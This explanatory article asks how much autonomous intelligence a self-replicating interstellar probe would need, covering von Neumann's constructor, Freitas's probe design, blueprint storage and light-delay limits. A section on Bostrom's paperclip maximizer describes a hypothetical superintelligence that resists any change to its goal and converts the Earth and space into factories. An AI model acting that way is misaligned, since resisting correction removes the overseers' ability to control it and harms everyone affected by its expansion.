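# How much autonomous intelligence a self-replicating interstellar probe would need

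## Self-replicating probes and the question of how clever they must be

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that flies to another star, builds copies of itself from the material it finds there, and launches the copies towards further stars. Nobody has built one. The idea is attractive because the sender pays for only the first few probes, and the rest are made from local rock and gas. If every probe makes two copies, the thirty-eighth generation alone outnumbers the roughly 250 billion stars of the Milky Way.

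Many writers call such a machine a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in the 1940s how a machine could copy itself. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, object to the name because they found no evidence that von Neumann ever applied his theory to interstellar exploration.

Designers largely agree on what such a probe must do. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020), a concept study for a machine that could copy part of itself with present or near-future technology, gives a typical list of tasks: harvest material, manufacture systems from it, generate power, land, navigate, take off, and control the machinery that does all this. Nearly all the thinking the probe must do falls under control, which the list covers in one line. Designers disagree about what sort of computer could handle it, and their proposals range from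 a stored program to a mind at least as capable as a human one.

### One turn of the cycle

In *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, Freitas (1980) worked out the numbers for a complete replication cycle. He started from Project Daedalus, a 1970s British Interplanetary Society study of an uncrewed flight past Barnard's star, about six light years away, and scaled up the ship so that it could stop there and reproduce.

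The builders assemble and fuel Freitas's probe in orbit around Jupiter. Its engines burn for four years and bring it to about 12 per cent of the speed of light. It coasts for 43 years, turns round so that the engines point forward, and brakes for about four more years. It then looks for a small moon of a gas giant to work on, because the planet's atmosphere holds fusion fuel and the moon holds most of the other elements. From orbit it sends down the *seed*, the small set of machines that lands first and grows into a full factory. The seed has a mass of 443 tonnes, compared with more than ten million tonnes for the fuelled probe at departure.

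On the moon, the seed's machines mine ore, refine it, and make parts that they assemble into more machines. For the first 500 years, they only expand the factory. Over the next 500 years, the factory builds a new probe while balloon-borne plants collect fuel from the planet's atmosphere. Before the probe leaves, the factory copies the stored description of the whole system into the probe's seed.

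The flight takes up about 5 per cent of this cycle, and mining, manufacturing and repair take up the rest. How intelligent the probe must be therefore depends mostly on what it takes to run a factory in a place no engineer has visited.

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) proposes launching probes from fixed launchers, so that each probe carries rockets only for braking. The probes travel directly to distant targets instead of hopping from star to star, so two or three generations are enough to reach nearly every star. The paper also distinguishes the probe, which is everything that leaves the launcher, from the *replicator*, the part that lands and copies itself. In Freitas's design, the seed is the replicator before it has grown.

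A factory's *closure* is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and information that it can supply for itself. A factory that makes everything except its own computer chips has high closure but still stops when the chips run out. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, recounts how the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse approached the same problem in 1967 by considering what a replicator takes from its surroundings, which he called its "frame". The more elaborate the frame a machine needed, the less autonomous he considered it. For practical purposes, Zuse was willing to leave information and control in the frame too. That works when engineers are nearby, but a probe at another star has to bring its control with it.

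### Where the idea came from

Von Neumann supplied the theory of the *universal constructor*, a machine that can build any machine in a broad class, including itself, from a description of it. Separately, the physicist J. D. Bernal proposed self-reproducing spacecraft in 1929. In 1960 the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell suggested sending automated messengers to wait near other stars and repeat back any radio signals they heard, though his messengers did not reproduce. The computer scientist Michael Arbib combined the two ideas in 1974, imagining machines that copy themselves each time they have travelled a fixed distance, so that the expanding sphere of probes never thins out. Nigel Calder and Chris Boyce published similar speculations in books of 1978 and 1979, and in 1980 Freitas added engineering figures. In the same year the physicist Frank Tipler used the idea to argue that we are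 alone: a civilisation capable of interstellar travel would build such probes, they would have reached us by now, and we see none. His argument relied largely on the probes' low cost. In a passage that Centauri Dreams quotes, the probes that follow the first few successes go out "with no further expense to the original species". Carl Sagan and William Newman published a rebuttal, and the dispute continues; Armstrong and Sandberg sharpened it in 2013 by extending the probes' reach to other galaxies. In *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, Hein and Baxter (2018) examined the on-board computer, which they thought earlier work had described in little detail. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, asked what traces a visiting probe might have left on the Moon and among the asteroids.

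### The paperclip maximizer

Most of these authors imagined explorers or colonists sending the probes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests a different sender in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He describes a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose sole goal is "to manufacture as many paperclips as possible". This imagined AI, the *paperclip maximizer*, would resist any attempt to change its goal. If a programming team produced one by mistake, it would first transform the Earth and then turn "increasing portions of space into paperclip manufacturing facilities". The paperclips stand for any goal that is simple, arbitrary and without an upper limit.

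In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a machine with a stupid goal need not be stupid itself. Bostrom (2003) also lists self-reproducing interstellar probes among the technologies that a superintelligence would be likely to develop. So the maximizer has a reason to go to other stars, and quite possibly the means.

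There are two views on whether a successful paperclip maximizer would leave behind a universe with much intelligence in it. On one view, there would be many minds, because turning unfamiliar planets into paperclips takes surveying, mining and engineering that the maximizer could not direct from light years away, so each star system would need a capable mind of its own. On the other view, the maximizer could work out a complete plan at home and send simple machines to follow it. Any computer beyond what the plan required would use matter and energy that could have gone into paperclips, so nearly all of the universe would become paperclips.

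These two views conflict over the probe because every site needs the same kind of computer. This galaxy has some 250 billion stars, and Armstrong and Sandberg count about four billion galaxies within reach of probes launched at 99 per cent of the speed of light. Across that many sites, the computers would amount to a vast number of simple controllers if the work needs only something like a thermostat, but to a larger population of engineers than has ever lived if it needs something like an engineer.

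The work at a site sets only the minimum amount of computing needed there. A maximizer might install more if the extra thinking led to more paperclips overall. Bostrom leaves open how many minds there would be. Copying an artificial mind requires almost nothing except hardware, so minds could become very numerous, but it might be more efficient to put all the computing into a single intellect.

### Four grades of competence

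To compare designs we need a measure of how clever a machine is, but Hein and Baxter note that no existing framework for measuring the capabilities of AI has won general acceptance. They sort probes by mission instead. Their Explorer carries out a science programme that its designers set in advance, their Philosopher devises its own, their Founder prepares a habitat for settlers, and their Ambassador speaks to aliens. The four grades below, by contrast, describe how much a probe must be able to do unaided. They come from no published source and serve here only to compare designs.

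The lowest grade is a *fixed program*, which carries out stored steps without changing them. A player piano, for example, plays a note for every hole in its roll, even if the hole is a tear.

*Adaptive control* adjusts stored procedures to variation that the designers foresaw. For example, a car's cruise control opens the throttle going uphill and eases off going downhill because its designers anticipated hills, but it has no procedure for a flooded road.

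In *on-site design*, a machine works out procedures, parts or processes that are not in the blueprint, the stored description of the probe and its factory. A plumber does this by making an adapter from whatever is in the van when no modern fitting matches an old pipe.

*General intelligence* is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems of almost any kind, including new science, at human level or above. A country doctor would use it if she saw an illness that no textbook describes, traced it to one well, and worked out how the village could get its water from somewhere else.

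The grade describes what a job requires, though the plumber who does it could no doubt do many other things. One probe may well need different grades for different jobs, such as adaptive control for steering and on-site design for refining an unfamiliar ore.

The step from the second grade to the third matters most for what follows. Hein and Baxter draw much the same line using automata theory, the mathematics of abstract machines, in which a constructor builds a machine from an instruction and a designer produces that instruction. They think the hardest task for a self-replicating probe's AI is adapting the probe's design to the resources of the system it has reached, which would put the AI at the third grade at least. Ellery also holds that such probes need AI to function effectively, though with its wider capabilities constrained by its makers so that it does no harm.

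Descriptions of the intelligence Freitas's probe needs differ by at least one grade, and possibly two. According to Armstrong and Sandberg, it needs only "basic AI". Freitas wrote that the Daedalus computers would have to be capable of "lateral thinking and intuition", and that those of the self-replicating version would be at least ten times more complicated.

### Three questions in one

It is hard to say how clever the probe must be, partly because the question combines three others with separate answers: what the probe must know, what it must work out for itself, and how much computing that takes.

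The information a probe needs can be kept in a data store, which need not be intelligent, however large it is. Freitas assumed that describing a machine takes about 10,000 bits per kilogram. The factory and the unfuelled probe together have a mass of about 906,000 tonnes, so describing them would take 9 × 10¹² bits, or a little over a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. The probe does not have to carry all of this information at launch. Tipler pointed out that the senders could radio plans for newer devices to a probe that had already arrived.

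The stored blueprint leaves some decisions open, such as which moon the seed should land on and which repair comes first when two machines fail together. Freitas assigns these decisions to the computers, along with responding to emergencies and unexpected events, but does not explain how they would carry them out. The more the designers foresee, the less the probe has to work out on site, so a large enough blueprint can replace some intelligence. How much it can replace depends on the geology of the destination as well as on computer science. Hein and Baxter argue that a system with only pre-trained responses achieves almost nothing once its surroundings stop resembling its training data. A detailed blueprint and adaptive control may be enough for much of the work if other planetary systems are much like ours, but otherwise the probe will have to do some of the design itself.

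A probe may need a lot of computing without needing inventive thought, just as weather forecasting needs a supercomputer but no invention. Freitas's seed carries 54.4 tonnes of memory stores and 9.75 tonnes of decision-making computers. He scaled the second figure from Daedalus, which had ten tonnes of computers for a payload of 450 tonnes. He supposed that the new task was ten times as complex and that the hardware would be ten times better, so he kept the same ratio. The 9.75 tonnes therefore follow from the weight of the seed, not from a count of the decisions it has to make, and do not measure the intelligence it needs. *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (2016) argues that the computing payload drives the design of the whole spacecraft, so an error in this figure would affect more than the computer.

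## What copying requires: a description, a builder and no understanding

Copying is the only one of the probe's tasks that has been proved possible without intelligence. Von Neumann showed that a machine can build a complete copy of itself by following stored instructions. However, he assumed that the machine would have ready-made parts around it, and a probe that arrives at another star will find none.

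### Von Neumann's construction

Von Neumann started from the puzzle of why plants and animals don't get simpler with every generation, when it seems that machines building other machines should. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, and it seems natural that any maker must be, because it needs a full description of the product as well as the equipment to act on it.

The answer came in 1948, when von Neumann, in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, described a reservoir in which about a dozen kinds of simple part float in large numbers. A machine made of the same parts floats among them. It has four components:

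- The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine that these parts can form, collects the parts and assembles that machine.
- The copier, B, reads any description and makes a second one identical to it.
- The controller, C, switches A and B on in the right order.
- The description, I, is a chain of parts that encodes a machine, much as the holes in a piano roll encode a tune.

Von Neumann calls the first three together D. He then writes a description of D, labeled I_D, and inserts it into D. The controller has the constructor follow I_D to build a second D with an empty slot for its description. Next, the copier duplicates I_D, and the controller puts the duplicate in the slot and separates the new machine from its parent. Parent and offspring are now identical, and the offspring can begin the same cycle.

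Von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which Arthur Burks edited and completed after von Neumann's death, sketches the hardware for a self-replicating machine. Some parts carry and combine signals. The rest are girders, muscles that contract on a signal, and tools that weld or cut joints. The description is a zigzag chain of girders, with an extra girder attached at a joint for a 1 and none for a 0. The machine identifies parts by testing them. For example, a girder does not pass on a signal, and a muscle contracts when it receives one.

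A machine could also copy itself by inspecting its own body instead of reading a stored description. Von Neumann considered a tool that searches over an object, lists its parts and builds a copy from the list. He thought it simpler to start from the list, because a machine's parts connect in all directions and the tool would struggle to keep track of which ones it had already recorded, whereas it can read a list stored as a chain from one end to the other. Freitas describes two later schemes, by a researcher named Laing, in which machines reproduce by self-inspection, so a machine can reproduce without a stored description. A probe would in practice almost have to carry one, however, because the seed that lands is a tiny fraction of the ship it has to build, and inspecting the seed would not reveal the design of the main engines.

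### Two uses for one description

The machine uses the description twice. The constructor follows it as a set of instructions, each of which triggers an action such as fetching a girder or welding a joint. The copier duplicates the entries one by one without interpreting them.

An offspring needs a description too, so if the parent could only follow its own description, that description would have to include instructions for building a description. Those instructions would have to include instructions for building themselves, and the text would never end. Von Neumann avoids this because I_D describes only D, the body with its empty slot. The copier fills the slot with a copy of I_D, which it can make without a description of I_D. A recipe card could work the same way if it ended, "Now photocopy this card and tape the copy to the cake box." Whoever received the box could repeat the whole procedure,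 even though the card contains no description of itself.

D exists before I_D, and adding I_D does not change D, so no step depends on something that does not exist yet.

Programmers know the same trick from the *quine*, a program that prints its own source code. An English version is: Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Following the instruction reproduces the full text. The words outside the quotation marks are the instructions, and the words inside are the text to copy. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) matches the parts of a quine to A, B, C and the description, and derives both the quine and von Neumann's machine from Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in computability theory. For any computable rule f that turns programs into programs,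 the theorem guarantees some program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does. If f turns a text x into the program "print x", then e prints itself. If f turns a description x into the procedure "build the machine that x describes", then e builds itself. Self-copying is therefore an ordinary consequence of being able to follow instructions in general. The theorem does not cover where a physical machine would get its materials and parts.

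### How large the machine is

Floating parts are hard to reason about because every contact and weld needs its own rules. At the suggestion of the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, von Neumann moved the machine to a grid of square cells, almost all of them blank. Each cell is in one of 29 states, and at each time step its next state depends on its current state and those of its four neighbours.

Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, describes the building routine. The tape gives the new machine's position, width and height, and the state of each of its cells. The control unit reads the dimensions and extends an arm to the upper right corner of an empty rectangle. The arm then sweeps back and forth down to the lower left corner, setting each cell to its listed state as it withdraws from it. After that the machine copies its tape, attaches the copy to the new body and sends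 in a starting pulse. Von Neumann wanted the new body to be inert until the pulse arrived because a half-built machine that was already running could interfere with its own construction.

According to Freitas, the body of von Neumann's machine is a box of 80 by 400 cells, or 32,000 in all, and its tape has about 150,000 cells, nearly five for each cell of the body. Four binary digits can specify any of the ten states that the arm can leave in a cell, so a plain list of the body's cells would fill most of the tape. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, cites a 1955 estimate of about 200,000 cells for the whole machine. Von Neumann had guessed in 1949 that a machine would need millions of parts before it could make another as complex as itself. His own design came out well below that, though cells and floating parts are different things.

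Nobody ran von Neumann's machine for about forty years. Pesavento's *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* presented the first implementation, with some simplifications, in 1995. Freitas and Merkle point out that he could show the constructor working, but his computers could not simulate a full cycle of reproduction because the tape was too long. Today the cellular automaton simulator Golly includes a complete self-replicating machine in von Neumann's original grid, which anybody can run.

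All of this is a *fixed program*, the lowest of the four grades of competence. The floating version has to recognise parts, but it can do so with a few tests with known outcomes. Von Neumann described the copier as "nothing more subtle than a 'reproducer'", like a device that reads one punched tape and punches another.

The range of things a universal constructor can build comes from the descriptions somebody gives it, so "universal" does not imply intelligence. Von Neumann modelled the constructor on the universal computer, whose ability to imitate any other computer he called "no more mysterious than the ability to read a dictionary and a grammar". Copying does not require universality. Freitas and Merkle quote a later researcher, Barry McMullin, who calls it absurd overkill for a machine that only has to copy itself. The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explain that von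 Neumann knew simpler machines could replicate, but wanted universality because he was looking for machines that could evolve.

A universal constructor given a description of D and another machine F builds both. For a probe, D could be the factory on the ground and F the engines, tanks and shielding of the next probe. Changing F requires changing only the description, so the factory could build an improved engine from plans sent by radio.

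### The stockroom

A self-copying machine is less impressive the more its surroundings contribute to the copying. Burks gives the extreme example of a grid in which each cell is either on or off, and any cell next to an "on" cell switches on. A single "on" cell then reproduces itself without a constructor or a description, because the grid's rules produce the copies. To exclude such cases, he required the self-reproducing machine to be a general-purpose computer as well.

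Von Neumann's reservoir provides less for the machine than that grid, but it still holds an unlimited supply of finished, working parts, all of kinds that the machine can recognise. He told his audience that by taking the parts as given, one has "thrown half of the problem out the window", and possibly the more important half. He also put off the question of fuel and energy, and the machine cannot maintain itself.

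Freitas defends the stockroom on the ground that people need one too, containing air, water, and food with particular proteins, fats and vitamins. *Theoretical Background*, a chapter from a NASA study of self-replicating machines, quotes the mathematician John Kemeny making the same point, that if reproduction means making a copy out of nothing, neither a machine nor a human being can do it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that von Neumann cheated, but an engineer still has to fill the stockroom.

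The fewer ready-made parts a self-replicating machine finds in its surroundings, the longer its description has to be. By 1980 several people had built small physical devices that reproduced in surroundings prepared for the purpose, and Freitas reports that some simple machines of this general sort need as few as 30 bits for a complete description. Freitas concludes that a probe must carry far more descriptive data than any replicating machine so far, because it cannot pick up its parts "free". Von Neumann's machine had identical girders floating around it, so its tape only had to specify one. The probe's blueprint has to cover finding the ore, refining it, making the alloy and rolling the girder, and the results of those steps vary with the rock.

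### What living things get for free

Bacteria don't need finished parts to copy themselves. *Escherichia coli*, the common gut bacterium, can grow in water containing only a sugar and a few salts, from which it makes its own proteins, membranes and DNA. Its genome has about 4.6 million base pairs. Each base pair has four possible values and so holds two bits, which makes the genome about 9.3 million bits long, or a little over a megabyte.

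A cell uses its DNA in the way von Neumann described a few years before anyone knew the molecule's structure. Freitas and Merkle match the constructor to the ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions, and the copier to the enzymes that duplicate DNA. The controller corresponds to the molecules that switch genes on and off. The match is imperfect because a cell contains much else, but the cell does both translate its DNA and copy it untranslated.

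*E. coli* also reaches the second grade, *adaptive control*. When glucose runs out and lactose is present, it turns on the genes for digesting lactose. It has no brain, but it makes all its own parts from raw chemicals and adjusts the process to what is available. This is stronger evidence than von Neumann's proof because it concerns a real replicator in untidy surroundings. However, the bacterium can adapt only to chemicals its ancestors encountered.

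An even shorter description is enough if the environment supplies more of what the organism needs. In 2016 a team led by the J. Craig Venter Institute announced JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium with a genome cut down to little more than the genes it needs to live and divide. That genome has about 531,000 base pairs, or 1.1 million bits. It is about a ninth as long as that of *E. coli*, partly because the bacterium grows in a rich laboratory broth that supplies many of the molecules *E. coli* makes for itself.

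Both numbers understate the information needed to specify a cell. Von Neumann suspected that a natural gene holds "only general pointers, general cues" rather than a complete description, because it acts inside an organism that already works. The makers of JCVI-syn3.0 relied on such an organism when they put their synthetic genome into an existing bacterial cell, which already had ribosomes and a membrane. Physics also makes some instructions unnecessary. Many proteins fold into shape without any, and heat keeps the molecules in a cell moving. Parts therefore drift to where the cell needs them, much as they do in von Neumann's reservoir, whereas on an airless moon a machine would have to fetch every part.

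Armstrong and Sandberg use larger organisms to argue that a replicator could be very small. Their best example is the acorn. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram, and they describe an acorn as essentially a solar-powered machine that builds a giant factory for making more acorns. They concede that an asteroid is less hospitable than a forest floor, because a replicator there might have to move about to set up its first solar collectors and would have more difficulty extracting materials from the rock. But they note that it could use lasers, mass spectrometers and a detailed knowledge of chemistry, which nature lacks. On this basis they settle on a replicator of 30 grams.

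The acorn shows that a gram of matter can hold the instructions and starting equipment for a structure of several tonnes, with no thinking involved. But evolution took billions of years and an enormous number of failures to produce that design. Oaks and their surroundings also shaped each other, and the soil in which an acorn sprouts is itself largely the product of plants, fungi and bacteria. An oak can also lose nearly all its acorns and still reproduce. It drops thousands of them, and in a stable forest only about one grows up to replace it.

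A sender could copy this last strategy and launch many cheap, simple probes, expecting most to fail. This would work if probes failed by chance, for example by landing on a bad patch of ground. But if the rock at the destination lacks something the stored process needs, every probe will fail for the same reason, as every acorn would on bare basalt.

### What the blueprint weighs

At Freitas's figure of 10⁴ bits per kilogram of ship and factory, the blueprint is 9.06 × 10¹² bits long, about a million times the length of the *E. coli* genome.

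Freitas's magnetic memories held about 10⁹ bits per kilogram, so one copy of the blueprint took nine tonnes of memory. The seed carried 54.4 tonnes, an eighth of its mass, to hold six copies as protection against errors and accidents. Storage has become denser since 1980, and much denser storage is chemically possible. The table gives the mass of one copy in each medium, using Freitas's densities for paper and magnetic memory and Armstrong and Sandberg's for the other media.

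| Storage medium | Bits per gram | Mass of one blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Printed encyclopedia | 10³ | 9,060 tonnes |
| Magnetic memory, 1980 | 10⁶ | 9.06 tonnes |
| DNA, density shown in an experiment | 6 × 10²⁰ | 15 nanograms |
| DNA, average density | 9.13 × 10²⁰ | 10 nanograms |
| Diamond, with carbon-12 and carbon-13 atoms as bits | 5 × 10²² | 0.2 nanograms |

Ten nanograms is roughly the mass of 20,000 *E. coli* cells. The figures for DNA and diamond cover only the storage material. A real store would also need a container and equipment to read and write the data. The experiment in the table stored only 5.27 million bits, about half the information in an *E. coli* genome, so it demonstrated the density but not storage on the scale a probe would need.

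The weakest number in the calculation is probably the 10⁴ bits per kilogram. That is about 1,250 characters of text for each kilogram of machine, which may be plenty for a fuel tank but is far too little for a computer chip with billions of transistors. Freitas also multiplied by the total mass, which treats every machine in the factory as different. His factory has about 124 ore refineries and 7,700 repair robots, and one description of each type would do for all of them. The first error makes the estimate too low and the second makes it too high, and it is hard to say which is larger. Neither matters much for the weight of the description, because one copy in DNA would weigh only ten milligrams even if the true total were a million times higher.

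The blueprint could therefore contain a great deal of information. Armstrong and Sandberg quote an estimate of 2.4 × 10²¹ bits for all the data in the human world, which would fit into less than three grams of DNA. A probe could carry every geology paper and engineering manual ever written, along with the records of all the mines and factories on Earth, with almost no added weight.

Storing a response to every possible situation is much harder, because the number of situations grows much faster than storage capacity. Suppose a landing site can differ in a hundred yes-or-no features, such as whether the ore contains sulphur or whether the ground is frozen. There are then 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible combinations. Storing one bit for each would take about 1,400 tonnes of DNA, three times the mass of Freitas's entire seed, and most instructions would need more than one bit.

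Designers would store rules instead of a table. If each feature affects the work separately, a hundred rules are enough, and the machine that applies them can be as simple as von Neumann's. It gets harder when the features interact and the right treatment for frozen ground depends on the sulphur and a dozen other things. Hein and Baxter point out that a probe with its own manufacturing equipment can do a wider range of things, but that if the equipment works from stored instructions, the designers still fix that range before launch. Von Neumann's constructor has the same limit, because it can build anything that somebody has described to it but cannot write the description itself.

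## What light delay forces the probe to decide alone

Engineers at home could still write the missing description after launch and send it by radio. Whether it would arrive in time depends on the *light delay*, the time a signal takes to travel between them and the probe. A question and its answer together take twice that long, so the engineers can help only with decisions that can wait for the round trip.

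The table below shows how many complete exchanges would fit into four jobs at different distances. Freitas gives eight hours for the seed's descent from orbit and 500 years for the growth of the factory. For the ore survey, the table uses the one year that *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration* (Valdes and Freitas, 1980) arbitrarily allows for exploring a whole planetary system. The week for a machine fault is only an illustration, since the time available could range from a few minutes for a leaking fuel tank to years for a jammed conveyor.

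| Site | Question and answer | Landing (8 hours) | Machine fault (1 week) | Ore survey (1 year) | Factory growth (500 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 2.6 seconds | 11,000 | 240,000 | 12 million | 6 billion |
| Mars | 6 to 45 minutes | 10 to 80 | 220 to 1,700 | about 20,000 | about 10 million |
| Voyager 1's distance | 2 days | 0 | 3 | 182 | 91,000 |
| Barnard's Star | 12 years | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
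| Far side of the Galaxy | about 150,000 years | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Andromeda galaxy | 5.1 million years | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A radio signal now takes 24 hours to reach Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft (Gohd, 2026, *1 light-day from Earth!*), so engineers trying to repair it have to wait two days to see the effect of each command. *Voyager 1 passed one light-day amid a data outage* (Jspace News, 2026) reports that the spacecraft reached that distance on 18 November, four days after it had stopped sending anything except a carrier tone, the bare radio signal without data. The engineers can wait because Voyager is coasting through nearly empty space and little gets worse there in two days, whereas molten metal in a furnace would solidify in that time.

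### Forty questions from Barnard's Star

Freitas's factory would grow slowly enough for Earth to help with some problems. An exchange of messages between Barnard's Star and Earth takes about 12 years, so the senders could answer about forty questions, one after another, before the factory was finished. The factory grows by about 1.3 per cent a year, so it would be only 17 per cent larger when an answer arrived than when the question left. Advice about its layout, or about a refinery that keeps producing impure metal, would still be useful.

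The factory could even stop work while it waited. One 12-year halt would lengthen the full cycle of about 1,050 years by little more than 1 per cent, and ten halts by about 11 per cent. Designers could therefore program a slow factory to shut down whenever it met something unfamiliar, much as present-day spacecraft do. On-board computers would then have to handle only the seed's landing, which cannot be paused for 12 years, and any problems that get worse during a shutdown or disable the radio.

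This arrangement needs somebody at home to keep answering for 500 years, and Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer, doubted that any society would. In a letter printed in Physics Today's *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a 1982 set of replies to Tipler, he saw no evidence that humans pursue research goals lasting ten or more lifetimes. He also thought that a prudent society would keep its machines within a few hundred parsecs so that it could control them. But 300 parsecs is nearly 1,000 light years, and at that distance the senders would wait almost 2,000 years to learn whether an order had worked. One of Freitas's probes could complete nearly two cycles in that time. The senders could hardly supervise such a machine, though they could set limits on it before launch.

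A probe might get advice more quickly from its parent than from home. Valdes and Freitas have each probe report home through the chain of its ancestors, mainly to simplify their mathematics, but the same links could carry questions. In their model, suitable stars are about 13 light years apart on average. A factory at one star could send a question to a factory at the next and get an answer in about 27 years, so it could do this 18 times while it grew, even on the far side of the Galaxy. The parent could help only if it had more information or a better computer. Such a network might need only one capable mind for a group of neighbouring stars, but that mind would still have to be located among them.

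### No questions from Andromeda

*Twin Paradox in de Sitter Spacetime* (2010) gives the distance to Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, as about 2.56 million light years. If a replicator there completed a building cycle every five years, the pace Armstrong and Sandberg assume for the early stages of taking Mercury apart, it would complete about a million cycles before receiving an answer to its first question. Shutting down to wait for an answer would halt its work for 5.1 million years each time.

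How much a probe must decide alone depends as much on how fast it works as on how far away it is. At Barnard's Star, the same replicator would finish two replication cycles and start a third before the first answer came back. A maximizer trying to replicate quickly would therefore have to leave more decisions to its probes than Freitas did, even at the nearest stars.

### Sending plans and minds by radio

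Tipler suggested radioing plans for newer devices to the probe, which would let the senders help without waiting for it to ask. *More Recent Developments* quotes his conclusion that a von Neumann machine "cannot become obsolete", because the latest plans can be sent to it at the speed of light. Freitas's probe needs about 51 years to reach Barnard's Star and a radio message needs six, so plans sent 45 years after launch could reach the probe as it arrived. Tipler's own probe would travel at about 30 kilometres a second and take some 60,000 years to make the same trip, so without new plans it would arrive with obsolete designs.

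Hein and Baxter extend the idea from devices to the AI that runs them. They point out that engineers already update spacecraft software in flight, and suggest transmitting a complete AI to a probe at another star if AI at home is improving quickly. The AI could study the new system and then transmit itself, with its experience, home or to another probe. *More Recent Developments* describes a related proposal by the physicist Max Tegmark, in which probes prepare a planet and then set up a superintelligent AI there, perhaps with information sent from home.

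If this works, a probe can leave home with a much simpler mind than it will eventually need. But it has to reach the star, land and get a receiver working before it can receive any help there. Freitas's ship carries about 100 tonnes of sensing and communications equipment and could receive transmissions on the way. Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator would probably have to build a large antenna first, using only the skills it left with.

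An AI sent by radio also needs a computer to run on. If the probe did not bring a large enough one, the factory must make it, and computer chips are among the hardest things to make. Freitas estimated that, per kilogram of machinery, his chip-making robots would produce about 1,600 times less than his robots for making bulk parts. The AI could take over a factory that already worked well, but it would arrive too late to help get the factory working.

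Bandwidth is another limit, and it matters most for large messages. Voyager 1 normally sends its science data at 160 bits per second. At that rate, Freitas's blueprint of 9.06 × 10¹² bits would take about 1,800 years to send, while the description of a single one-tonne machine, at his 10,000 bits per kilogram, would take 17 hours. Sending a mind would take longer still, since Armstrong and Sandberg put the connections in a human brain at about 100 terabytes, or 8 × 10¹⁴ bits, 88 times the size of the blueprint. A link fast enough to send the blueprint in a year, at about 290,000 bits per second, would take 88 years to send the mind.

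A signal weakens with the square of the distance. Barnard's Star is about 2,200 times as far away as Voyager 1, so the same transmitter would give a signal 4.7 million times weaker. Larger antennas, more power or lasers could make up for this, and a civilisation that can launch starships can presumably provide them. The light delay also makes it impractical for the probe to ask for a garbled passage again, so the sender has to include enough repetition for the probe to correct errors by itself.

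The senders' knowledge of the site is also out of date. A question from Barnard's Star takes six years to reach them, and their answer takes another six to return. This delay hardly matters for geology, because an ore body will have the same composition 12 years later, but a cracked bearing will not be in the same condition. If the senders transmit plans without waiting for a question, they can design a better engine without knowing anything about the site, but to design a refinery for a particular rock they need to know what is in it. Tipler's argument therefore deals with obsolescence much better than with unexpected problems at the site.

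### Targets beyond any conversation

Gravity holds together our own group of galaxies, which includes Andromeda, so the senders could eventually get an answer from anywhere in it, however long the delay. The accelerating expansion of space carries more distant groups away. Light that leaves us today will never reach a galaxy now more than about 16.6 billion light years away.

This limit is the *event horizon*, the greatest distance that light setting out now can ever cover. People often explain it by saying that galaxies beyond it recede faster than light, as Armstrong and Sandberg briefly do, but we can observe some galaxies that are receding that fast (*Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, 2025).

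Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the 16.6 billion light years as a travel budget. He uses comoving distances, which measure how far apart galaxies are today and leave out later expansion. Suppose that a probe covers a distance R at a constant fraction v of the speed of light. Light could have covered R/v in the same time, so the trip uses up that much of the budget. Each later signal between the probe and home uses up another R. If n signals are to follow the arrival, the budget gives

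R/v + nR = 16.6 billion light years,

and so R = 16.6v/(1 + nv) billion light years.

With n = 1, the probe can only report its arrival. Asking a question and getting an answer requires n = 2. As v approaches 1, the maximum distance for n = 2 approaches 5.5 billion light years, and only one twenty-seventh of the volume that the probes can reach lies within that distance. Seven-eighths of the reachable volume is too far away for even a report of arrival to get home. Olson compares settling this outer region to "colonizing the interior of a black hole".

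Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast, and the expansion of the universe gradually slows them relative to the galaxies they pass. The next table applies Olson's accounting to the probes' paths, using Armstrong and Sandberg's values for the expansion and assuming that each probe sends its first message as soon as it arrives.

| Launch speed | Farthest target (billion light years) | Galaxies reached | Can report arrival | Can ask and get an answer |
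|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 4.0 | 116 million | 82% | 53% |
| 80% of light speed | 7.6 | 762 million | 53% | 21% |
| 99% of light speed | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | 19% | 6% |

At the highest speed, about 94 per cent of the galaxies that the probes reach are more than about 5.1 billion light years away, too far for a probe there ever to complete a single exchange with home. Faster probes can still exchange messages with home from more galaxies, about 230 million at 99 per cent of light speed compared with about 60 million at 50 per cent, because they reach the nearer galaxies sooner, when more time remains for an exchange.

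The quasar 3C 324, about 12.1 billion light years away, lies deep in the silent region. *Twin Paradox in de Sitter Spacetime* uses it as an example of a place that a traveller could reach but never return from. A probe launched at 99 per cent of light speed could also get there, but its signal reporting the arrival would never reach home.

Tipler's one-way updates work over greater distances than questions do, because light from home can reach any galaxy that a probe can reach. But for the farthest targets in the table, an update sent more than about 2.3 billion years after launch would never arrive.

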